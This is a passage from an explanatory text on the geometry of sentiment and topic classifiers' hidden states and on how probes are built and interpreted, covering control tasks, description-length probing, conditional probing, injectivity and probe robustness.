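### Topics, stars and independent emotions

Aitken and colleagues applied the same method to other kinds of labels and found that the shape depended on how many independent quantities the network had to store to choose a label.

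Suppose a network sorts news into sport, business and world affairs by counting words typical of each. It could store three counts, but two differences between them are enough, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Removing the total flattens the three-dimensional space of counts along the direction (1, 1, 1) into a plane. In that plane, the three axes point 120 degrees apart, towards the corners of a triangle.

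The same argument gives N − 1 quantities for N exclusive topics. The corresponding shape is a simplex, which is a line for two topics, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. On artificial texts with up to ten classes, more than 95% of the variance lay in N − 1 dimensions. Networks trained on four news topics produced an approximate tetrahedron.

A network trained to tell ramen from pizza should therefore arrange its states along a line, as one trained on sentiment does, but different words would move the state. "Wonderful" would push the sentiment network's state along its line and have little effect in the dish network. In the news networks, "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner, while most words hardly moved it.

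Star ratings have five exclusive labels, so the head could use up to four independent quantities. In a network trained on Yelp ratings, however, more than 98% of the variance lay in two dimensions. One roughly followed sentiment, from bad to good, and the other followed intensity, from lukewarm to emphatic. To show why intensity matters, Aitken and colleagues built an artificial language with two scores per word:

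| Word | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| awesome | 2 | 1 |
| good | 1 | −0.5 |
| okay | 0 | −2 |
| bad | −1 | −0.5 |
| awful | −2 | 1 |

Two uses of "good" add up to (2, −1), which is four stars under their rule, while a single "awesome" gives (2, 1), which is five stars. Both have a sentiment score of 2, so sentiment alone can't distinguish them. Networks trained on this language behaved much like those trained on real ratings. Networks trained on an artificial language with only a sentiment score matched them less closely.

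The head needs only a line, not a plane, to separate three ordered labels. If s is the position on that line and the scores for "good", "middling" and "bad" are s, 0.5 and −s, then "middling" wins whenever s is between −0.5 and 0.5. The second dimension comes from the way people write reviews. The loss could also change how the class averages are arranged. Complete neural collapse under cross-entropy would put the averages for five equally common ratings at the corners of a four-dimensional simplex. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that ordinal regression, which builds the order of the labels into the loss, puts the class averages on one line.

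Emotion labels differ because a text can have several at once. Aitken and colleagues used Reddit comments labelled for "admiration" and "approval", and resampled them so that all four combinations of the two labels were equally common. Each label is a separate yes-or-no decision, so the evidence for one matters regardless of the evidence for the other. The network used two dimensions, although two mutually exclusive labels would have needed only one. On artificial texts, the network's states filled a square for two independent labels and a cube for three, and the general shape for N labels is an N-dimensional hypercube. A network that treated the eight combinations of three labels as unrelated topics would need seven dimensions instead of three.

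With three real emotions, the result was closer to a plane than to a cube. Aitken and colleagues suspect the unbalanced data caused this, since few comments had more than one of the labels. If nearly every comment has exactly one label, the labels are almost mutually exclusive, and three mutually exclusive labels need only two dimensions.

| Training label | What the network must store | Shape |
|---|---|---|
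| Positive or negative | The balance between the two | Line |
| One of N topics | N − 1 differences in evidence | Simplex |
| One to five stars | Sentiment and intensity | Plane |
| N independent emotions | N separate amounts of evidence | Hypercube |

### Predicting the shape from word counts

Aitken and colleagues could predict the shapes for topics and stars without looking inside a network. They counted how often each word occurred in the training texts of each class, then used latent semantic analysis, which approximates all the counts using a small number of patterns.

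These invented counts show how it works for stars:

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 10 | 10 | 18 | 34 | 58 |
| good | 8 | 23 | 32 | 35 | 32 |
| okay | 10 | 34 | 42 | 34 | 10 |
| awful | 58 | 34 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

Each word has a row of five counts, and each row is exactly an average of 26 plus some multiple of each of two patterns. The first pattern, (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), rises from one star to five. The second, (2, −1, −2, −1, 2), is high at both ends and low in the middle. The row for "amazing" includes 12 times the first pattern and 4 times the second, while the multiples for "okay" are 0 and −8. The average measures only how common a word is, which doesn't help to choose a rating. The two multiples are useful for that, and they correspond to sentiment and intensity respectively.

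In the real Yelp data, two patterns explained more than 95% of the variance in the word counts. Two were also enough for three news topics, and the topics' positions in the plane they form matched the rows of the network's head. This match suggests that the main shape comes from the relation between words and labels in the training data. But word counts ignore order, so they can't predict the additional plane for "not" and "extremely".

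### The four reviews under different labels

The table below shows roughly where idealised networks would place the four reviews. For stars, it gives "wonderful" the scores that "awesome" has in the artificial language. The topic network has a third label, burgers, so that its labels form a triangle.

| Training label | Wonderful ramen | Awful ramen | Wonderful pizza | Awful pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
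| Positive or negative | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ramen, pizza or burgers | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| One to five stars | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Admiration and disgust, independently | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Positive and about ramen, independently | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Whether vectors are trained on sentiment, stars or emotion, those for the ramen reviews are in the same places as those for the pizza reviews. Training on stars would become useful if someone wrote "The ramen was okay", because that review would be at (0, −2), far from the others. With training on emotion, a review that expresses both admiration and disgust, for example admiration for the food and disgust at the toilets, would be in another corner of the emotion square.

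Only the last network gives all four reviews different vectors. These are the same vectors as in the first worked example of a sentiment head, where the dish could be extracted but the head didn't use it. The dish entry would help a network trained on both labels to predict the dish, but it would be unnecessary for a network trained on sentiment alone.

### How much the shapes depend on the set-up

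The networks behind these results were small by current standards. Those that Aitken and colleagues trained on real texts had states of 256 or 512 numbers. The number of dimensions the states occupied also depended on how strongly the training penalized squared weights. As the penalty increased, the plane for star ratings shrank to a line and then to a point, and accuracy dropped sharply each time. With the weakest penalties, the states extended beyond two dimensions and the networks used word order, though two dimensions were still nearly enough to separate the ratings. The very clean shapes are therefore partly the result of a penalty that removed some of the networks' processing of context.

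A strong penalty also flattened the tetrahedron for four news topics into a square. Words that counted for sport tended to count against business, with a correlation of −0.81, and the two topics ended up at opposite corners in 26 of 30 training runs. In the other four, sport was opposite science and technology, whose correlation with sport was −0.61. So word statistics still influenced which topics ended up furthest apart after the penalty removed a dimension.

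The rule of N − 1 dimensions can fail without any such penalty. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small recurrent networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions, but a network with 16 numbers in its state used five. The number of dimensions varied with the size of the state, and some networks used fewer than six without losing accuracy. A head can separate seven labels in two dimensions if its rows point in seven directions around a circle.

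Some of the geometry carried over. The final states formed seven clear clusters, each lined up with one row of the head. But Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found only three to five stable points in the networks they examined, fewer than the number of intents, rather than a continuous surface of fixed points. The requirement that the head separate the labels seems to predict the final vectors better than any exact rule about dimensions.

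### Related shapes in transformers

A transformer uses attention instead of moving a single state along a line as it processes a text, so the last token can draw directly on "ramen" even if the word came 170 tokens earlier. The argument about forgetting therefore doesn't apply, but the argument about softmax does, because the head is the same. However, the closest evidence on shapes mostly comes from transformers trained on something other than text labels.

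In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. Someone who knew the process could calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. These three probabilities add up to 1, so they define a point in a triangle. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final layer recovered these points and the fractal pattern they form. When the researchers shuffled which point belonged to which sequence, the map sent every sequence to the centre of the triangle.

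They also tested a process in which different probabilities for the hidden states often lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The final layer did not preserve the full arrangement, but a linear map from all layers together recovered it. The last vector can therefore lose distinctions that aren't needed for the immediate output, while earlier layers keep them. In a sentiment classifier, h might likewise lack information about the dish that an earlier layer still contains.

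Evidence on ordered quantities is mixed. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) trained transformers only to judge which of two neighbouring items in a hidden order comes first. A proof for a simplified model shows that weight decay then puts the items' representations on a line, because it removes every component that doesn't affect the comparison.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined pretrained Gemma and Qwen models that had not been trained on the ordered labels. For the column number in a table, one direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance among the average vectors. It took two or three directions to reach 90% for indentation in computer code, and four or five for the size of numbers, with no clear order. So an ordered label doesn't guarantee that the vectors form a simple ordered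 shape. Bassi and Tomar also point out that averages can lie along a line while the individual vectors spread out in other ways.

The emotion structure most similar to the star-rating plane has one axis for valence, from negative to positive, and one for arousal, from calm to excited. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found these two directions in large language models, with emotions such as joy, anger and sadness arranged in a circle. The method looked for directions that matched the models' own valence and arousal ratings of 27 emotion words, so the axes are a less surprising result than the circle. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that also found emotions organised by valence and arousal in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

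*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) is closer to the classifiers considered here because it maps text vectors before and after fine-tuning on labels. Fine-tuning made neighbouring texts more likely to share a label, but each class still occupied several separate regions. Texts with the same label therefore still differed in some systematic way. If ramen and pizza reviews fell into different regions, for example, a probe could be trained to tell the dishes apart.

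## How is a probe built, and what does its score mean?

Probing involves two classifiers and two datasets. In Belinkov's notation, the original model f, such as a sentiment classifier, is trained on the original dataset D_O. For a text x, f_l(x) is the hidden vector at layer l. The probe g takes f_l(x) and predicts a property z, such as the dish. Researchers train and test g on a probing dataset D_P, whose texts are labeled for z. The probe's score, PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), is often its accuracy. Changing any of these four inputs can change the score, although people often report it as a fact about f alone.

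Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and other properties. In 2016, Alain and Bengio proposed probes for the layers of image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The same year, Adi and colleagues tested whether sentence vectors contain information about the sentence's length and the words in it. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) extended the list to ten properties, including the main verb's tense and the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree.

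### The procedure

1. Freeze the network, because further training would change the vectors under study.
2. Choose a layer and a way of pooling the token vectors. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, averaged the token vectors of each question and trained a separate probe on each of an encoder's 12 layers.
3. Collect texts with labels for the property and run them through the network. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 training sentences per property, with the same number for each value, so that always guessing one value would gain nothing.
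4. Split the texts into sets for training, tuning and testing. Kokot and Poelman used 70%, 15% and 15%. In their tense task, Conneau and colleagues also made sure that no main verb form from the training set came up again in the test set. Otherwise a probe could simply memorise that "walked" goes with "past".
5. Train the probe on the training vectors and measure its accuracy on the test vectors.
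6. Compare that accuracy with the accuracy of classifiers that use simpler inputs.

The last step matters because a text often contains several clues to the same property. Even with separate verbs in each set, a classifier that used only word frequencies got the tense right in 77.7% of sentences, against 50% for guessing. Most sentences with several verbs keep to one tense, so the other verbs also indicated the tense.

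Kokot and Poelman trained probes to distinguish yes-no questions from questions with words such as "who" and "when". In Arabic, the best probe reached 85.7%, well below the 97.4% of a classifier that used only weighted counts of word pieces. Counts are enough in Arabic because it has an explicit particle for yes-no questions. In Japanese, where the final particle is often the same for both types, the probe reached 82.6% and the count-based classifier only 64.1%.

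### A dish probe on the four reviews

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the four reviews vectors with a large sentiment entry and a small trace of the dish:

| Review | h | Probe's score | Probability of "ramen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ramen was wonderful | (1, 0.1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| The ramen was awful | (−1, 0.1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| The pizza was wonderful | (1, −0.1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| The pizza was awful | (−1, −0.1) | −3 | 0.05 |

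A linear probe predicts "ramen" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s is a weighted sum of the entries of h. The weights start at zero, so every review initially gets a probability of 0.5. Training raises the weight on the second entry. The weight on the first stays at zero because each dish has one good and one bad review. With weights (0, 30), the probe identifies the dish correctly in all four reviews, although the dish accounts for only 1% of the variance in h.

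The probe's score depends less on the size of the trace than on its size relative to other variation in the same direction. If unrelated factors added normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the second entry, the probe would get 84% of a large test set right. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would get 58%.

What a probe's score shows depends on the reviews used to train and test it. If 80% of the ramen reviews were positive and 80% of the pizza reviews negative, a probe could reach 80% using only the sentiment entry. If "ramen" and "pizza" occur in both the training and the test reviews, a good score shows only that the vector contains some information about those words, not that it groups dishes by cuisine. To test for grouping by cuisine, one could train the probe on reviews of ramen and pizza and test it on reviews of udon and lasagne.

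### Can the probe learn the property itself?

A linear probe fails if the vector stores the dish in a combination of entries, as in the earlier example where equal signs meant ramen and opposite signs meant pizza. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, can learn such combinations. With one hidden layer it computes

softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

and each further layer adds another weight matrix and another ReLU. This flexibility raises the main difficulty with probing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves all of the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A high score might then be the probe's achievement more than the network's.

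"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" proposes also training the same probe on a task with random labels, called a control task. The real task was to predict the part of speech of English words, using 45 tags. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "ran" might be labelled an adjective everywhere. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

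Hewitt and Liang took their vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above its word embeddings:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weights of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
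| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The MLP's 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about grammar than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the hidden layers to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and made memorising harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help.

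Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, and that the probe uses this to guess their tags. The higher accuracy may therefore not mean that the first layer represents grammar better.

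*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to penalising memorisation, noting that people also have to memorise words to know a language, and that a plain look-up table is the best solution to the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels can't be in the vector. If the vector identifies the word, it also determines any tag assigned to that word. The control task therefore measures how easily a given probe can recognise words in given vectors and memorise facts about them.

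Even a probe with low selectivity can be informative about a sentiment classifier. Suppose a probe sorts twenty dishes into Japanese and Italian with 95% accuracy, and into two random groups with 94%. The one-point gap is low selectivity, and it means that the vectors don't necessarily arrange dishes by cuisine. But the probe could learn the random groups only if the vectors identified the individual dishes, so the vectors contain more than sentiment.

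This control works because the answer depends on a single word. Belinkov notes that it's less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences. Kokot and Poelman instead shuffled the labels among the questions. A probe trained on shuffled labels can't learn anything that would help with new questions, so this is closer to a comparison with guessing than to a test of memorisation.

### Counting bits instead of errors

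Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and their property labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, a label the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, so less probable labels would take more bits.

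Bob doesn't have the probe, so its cost must count too. In the online code, Alice and Bob train identical probes as the labels arrive. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe, both train on that block, and the probe then helps to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(y from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | x from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

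where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the position of the last example in block i, S is the number of blocks, x stands for the vectors, y for their labels, and θᵢ for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ examples. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 100% of the data.

Here are two invented sets of vectors for 800 reviews of ramen and pizza. Each probability is the one the probe assigns to the correct dish.

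| Reviews | Clear trace: probability | Bits | Faint trace: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.7 | 103 |
| 401–800 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.98 | 12 |
| Total | | 142 | | 301 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. The code for the faint trace is twice as long because its probe needed more examples to detect it. Both probes predict equally well by the last block, so their final accuracy would not show this difference.

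On ELMo's word embeddings, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, where shorter is better, was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Their alternative, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. A probe on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training on the real tags left 55 and 35 units in those layers, while training on random tags left 272 and 260.

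*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that measuring description length still requires choosing a kind of probe. Part of the gap in description length between real and random tags also comes from the labels, because a separate random tag for every word takes many bits to specify, however good the vectors are.

### What an untrained network and the plain text already provide

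An encoder with random weights can be a surprisingly strong baseline. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced the layers above them with random matrices. A probe on the first random layer got 95.7% of the tags right, compared with 97.8% on the trained layer. The gap in description length was wider, with 294,000 bits for the random layer and 192,000 for the trained one.

This baseline is especially useful for a sentiment classifier trained from scratch. Random weights mix the word embeddings without regard to any label, so they may pass on a trace of "ramen". If a dish probe scores 90% both before and after sentiment training, the training neither created nor removed the trace.

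Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg calculated floors for four well-known studies of language models. One had reported that Llama-2, a model from Meta, represents the locations of places. For places around the world, short letter sequences in their names predicted 61% of the variation in the coordinates, and the published probes closed 63% to 77% of the remaining gap to 100%. For places in New York City, the names predicted 33% of the variation, while the published probes predicted 22% and 36%. We can't tell from those scores whether the probes used a map of the city in the model or just borough names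 and street numbers in the text.

Another study had trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's hidden vectors. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the attributes.

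The floor for the dish is close to 100% because the word "ramen" is in the review, so a dish probe can't show that a network has computed anything about the dish. It can still test the claim that a sentiment vector reflects only its task, because that claim is about what information the network keeps. The useful comparisons for that test are the ceiling and the untrained encoder.

Hewitt and colleagues address a related problem. A simple baseline and the vector may hold different parts of the same information, and subtracting one score from the other then hides what the vector adds. Their method, conditional probing, trains one probe on the baseline B together with the vector h, and another on B with zeros in place of h:

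PERF([B; h]) − PERF([B; 0])

In the unbalanced reviews above, B could be the sentiment label, which alone predicts the dish with 80% accuracy. If adding the vector h raises the accuracy to 95%, h contains information about the dish that the sentiment label doesn't.

Hewitt and colleagues used word embeddings as the baseline for ELMo. ELMo's two layers added 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about the part of speech when measured by plain subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits when measured by conditional probing. About half of the apparent loss from the first layer to the second was therefore information that the word embeddings already held.

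### A vector cannot hold more than the text

The network computes h from the text and nothing else. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, h can't carry more information about a property z than the text x does:

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x)

Pimentel and colleagues add that if no two texts share the same vectors, one could in principle recover the text from its vectors. The text is then also a function of the vectors, so the inequality holds in both directions and the two sides are equal. BERT's vectors for a sentence would therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

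It follows that one should use the strongest probe available. A probe's cross-entropy on new data gives a lower bound on the information in the vector:

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − cross-entropy of the probe

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the vector encodes the property or the probe has learned it. But a perfect probe would only measure how well the text determines the property, which is a fact about language and not about the network.

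Real probes are imperfect, so they can misjudge which vectors contain more information. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with fastText embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors identify both the word and its context, so they can't contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's do. Yet the probes' estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they favoured fastText by 4.2%. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) discusses the formula for the error in such a comparison, which is the difference between how poorly the two probes fit their data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop focusing on the amount of information and instead define how easy it is to extract.

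Hewitt and colleagues offer such a definition. They compare the argument to encryption. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but only the original is of much use to a reader. Usable information counts only what a chosen family V of probes can extract:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

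where H_V(z | h) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(z) that any probe in V can reach when it sees h, and H_V(z) is the lowest it can reach without h. In the table at the start of this section, h gives linear probes 1 bit about the dish, which is all there is. In the arrangement with equal and opposite signs, linear probes get 0 bits, while probes that can multiply entries get 1. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

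A network can't add information to a text, but it can add usable information by rearranging it.

### Different prompts almost always get different vectors

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two texts share the same vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for decoder-only language models. Their proof covers models whose starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and which are trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability 1, no two different prompts have the same vector at their last token in such a model.

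In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. With the usual smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. They construct one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two vectors coincide. A training step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set with none, so training doesn't make the vectors coincide either.

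They also looked for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token vector in any of the models they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. Their algorithm SipIt then reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small without error, by trying tokens at each position until the vector matched. SipIt needs the vectors of all positions in a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

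The theorem has limits. Two words with identical embeddings would produce identical vectors, and computers store numbers with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also mentions. The theorem doesn't cover the convolutional classifier described earlier, which keeps only each filter's largest number. If replacing "ramen" with "pizza" changes none of those numbers, the two reviews have the same vector. Complete neural collapse would also give different reviews the same vector, but networks only approach it during training.

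For the models the theorem covers, saying that a vector "contains" some information is almost uninformative if "contains" only means that the information is present. The last vector contains the dish, the tense and the number of times the letter e occurs, because it determines the whole prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches an extension of the proof from hidden vectors to the model's output probabilities, so these also contain the dish. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information isn't the reason. That is correct, but any difference between two vectors satisfies the theorem, however small, so the theorem doesn't show whether sentiment training has made the dish harder to extract.

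### When the texts change

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers were, then tested them on increasingly different data. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on datasets with short answers:

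| The probe's training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The middle layer had a modest advantage on familiar data and usually a much larger one on unfamiliar data. Averaging over the answer's tokens also held up better than using a single token. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, a baseline that requires no probe, scored 0.57 throughout.

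Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked well when trained and tested within each dataset. They conclude that the information remains, but its relation to the hidden vector changes between datasets. A dish probe trained on restaurant reviews might fail on tweets because the dish is encoded along a different direction there. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar trouble with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

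In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, changed their word order or translated them, then tested whether probes could still separate the true ones from the false. They retrained the probes for each kind of text, so a change in the direction that separates true from false couldn't by itself explain a failure. On simple statements in their original form, the probes scored at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The scores fell as the text became less predictable to the language model, at about the same rate for linear and nonlinear probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the representation of truth is itself fragile.

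Garg's work suggests that a probe's score may also fall because the changed data contain less information about what is being probed. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity needed in the calculation. On new data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling, or best possible score, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe covered slightly more of the gap between floor and ceiling than before. Heavy typos could lower the ceiling for truth in the same way. A good translation shouldn't, so a drop in score on translated statements is better evidence that a representation is fragile.

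Researchers disagree about how far truth probes generalise. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with two classes, true and false, transferred poorly and partly relied on accidental correlations, while one type of multiclass probe did better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise well, and attributes inconsistent results to models that don't represent truth distinctly.

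A successful transfer is easier to interpret than a failed one. Garg found that a text-only classifier could judge statements about which of two numbers is larger with 97% to 99% accuracy, because the wording revealed the answer. The same classifier scored 49% on statements about Spanish translations, so wording can't explain why probes trained on the number statements reached 97% on the translation statements.

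### What a high score and a low score allow one to say

Suppose a linear probe reads the vectors at one layer of a sentiment classifier and identifies which of two dishes a review is about in 95% of new reviews, and both dishes have equally many positive reviews. A linear probe can therefore extract the dish from that layer for reviews of that kind, which refutes the claim that the vector reflects only sentiment. The score doesn't show that the dish was useless for the training task or that the classifier uses it. Showing the first requires a training set where the dish can't help to predict the label, and showing the second requires changing the vector and observing the output.

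The effect of sentiment training becomes visible only in comparison with the same encoder before training:

| Dish accuracy before | Dish accuracy after | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Training left the dish about as easy to extract |
| 95% | 70% | Training made it harder to extract |
| 70% | 95% | Training made it easier to extract |
| 50% | 50% | Little, because the probe may be too weak or have too few examples |

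Belinkov quotes early studies that took a low score to mean that the vector didn't contain the property. Adi and colleagues added a more careful alternative, that the vector might not encode the property in a useful way. For models that the injectivity theorem covers, only the second explanation is possible. A low score is more convincing if the same probe, with the same number of examples, succeeds on vectors from another network, and if larger probes also fail on the original vectors.

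If an MLP probe can identify the dish from the vector but a linear probe can't, the vector contains that information in a form that takes nonlinear computation to extract. The classifier head is linear, so it couldn't do that computation. A well-trained linear probe that stays at chance therefore indicates that a new linear head on the frozen encoder couldn't identify the dish either.

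## Does the vector hold anything besides its training label?

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained Kim's convolutional classifier to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, using about 39,000 reviews by 137 people. The classifier got 57.8% of ratings right on new reviews, against 42.6% for always guessing the most common rating. Its training labels did not include the reviewers' names. Song and Shmatikov then trained a second network to identify the author of each review from the classifier's last-layer vector. This network named the right person 33.1% of the time, against 15.9% for always naming the most prolific reviewer.

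Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. By their definition, an overlearned property is not part of the training task, is not a finer or coarser version of the label, and is not correlated with the label.

The last condition matters because some reviewers are more generous than others. If one person gives everything five stars, a vector that contains only the rating still helps to identify that person. Song and Shmatikov measured the correlation between author and rating with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect one, and found 0.033. With a correlation that weak, someone who knew only the exact rating could name the author at most about 19% of the time. A vector that identified authors more often than that would have to contain something else about them.

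That figure may be too low. Song and Shmatikov also trained the same kind of network to predict the age group of Twitter users, and it was right 76.2% of the time, against 45.2% for always guessing the most common group. From its vectors they could identify which of 151 users had written a tweet 38.5% of the time, against 6.9% for always guessing the most common author. Each user has only one age, so the author determines the label and Cramér's V should be 1, but the paper reports 0.134. If the Yelp figure is also too low, part of the 33.1% could come from the ratings. The Twitter result is also weaker evidence of overlearning, because recognising a user is a good way to predict that user's age.

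Song and Shmatikov suggest that overlearning happens when the texts or images under one label vary widely. Five-star reviews by 137 people express praise in many ways, so the network may have to learn general features that are useful for other tasks. As evidence, they trained two networks to tell men's faces from women's, using the same number of pictures for each, but one set showed 50 people and the other showed 500. Training on 500 people moved the network's vectors further from their random starting point. This result fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the extra change made individuals easier to identify.

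### Training data in which the property never varies

A researcher can rule out correlation with the label by keeping the property constant across the training set. If every review in the training set is about ramen, the dish can't help predict the sentiment. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, call such a training set a control dataset.

Their training task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected nearly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they drew a sample of the same size with mixed tenses. They trained the same encoders on each set, then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences. As in Conneau and colleagues' tense task, no main verb appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences. They repeated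 the experiment with the number of the subject and of the object (singular or plural) in place of tense.

These are the probe's accuracies for an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network running in both directions:

| Property | Guessing (%) | Property varied in training (%) | Property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 50.0 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
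| Number of the object | 50.0 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

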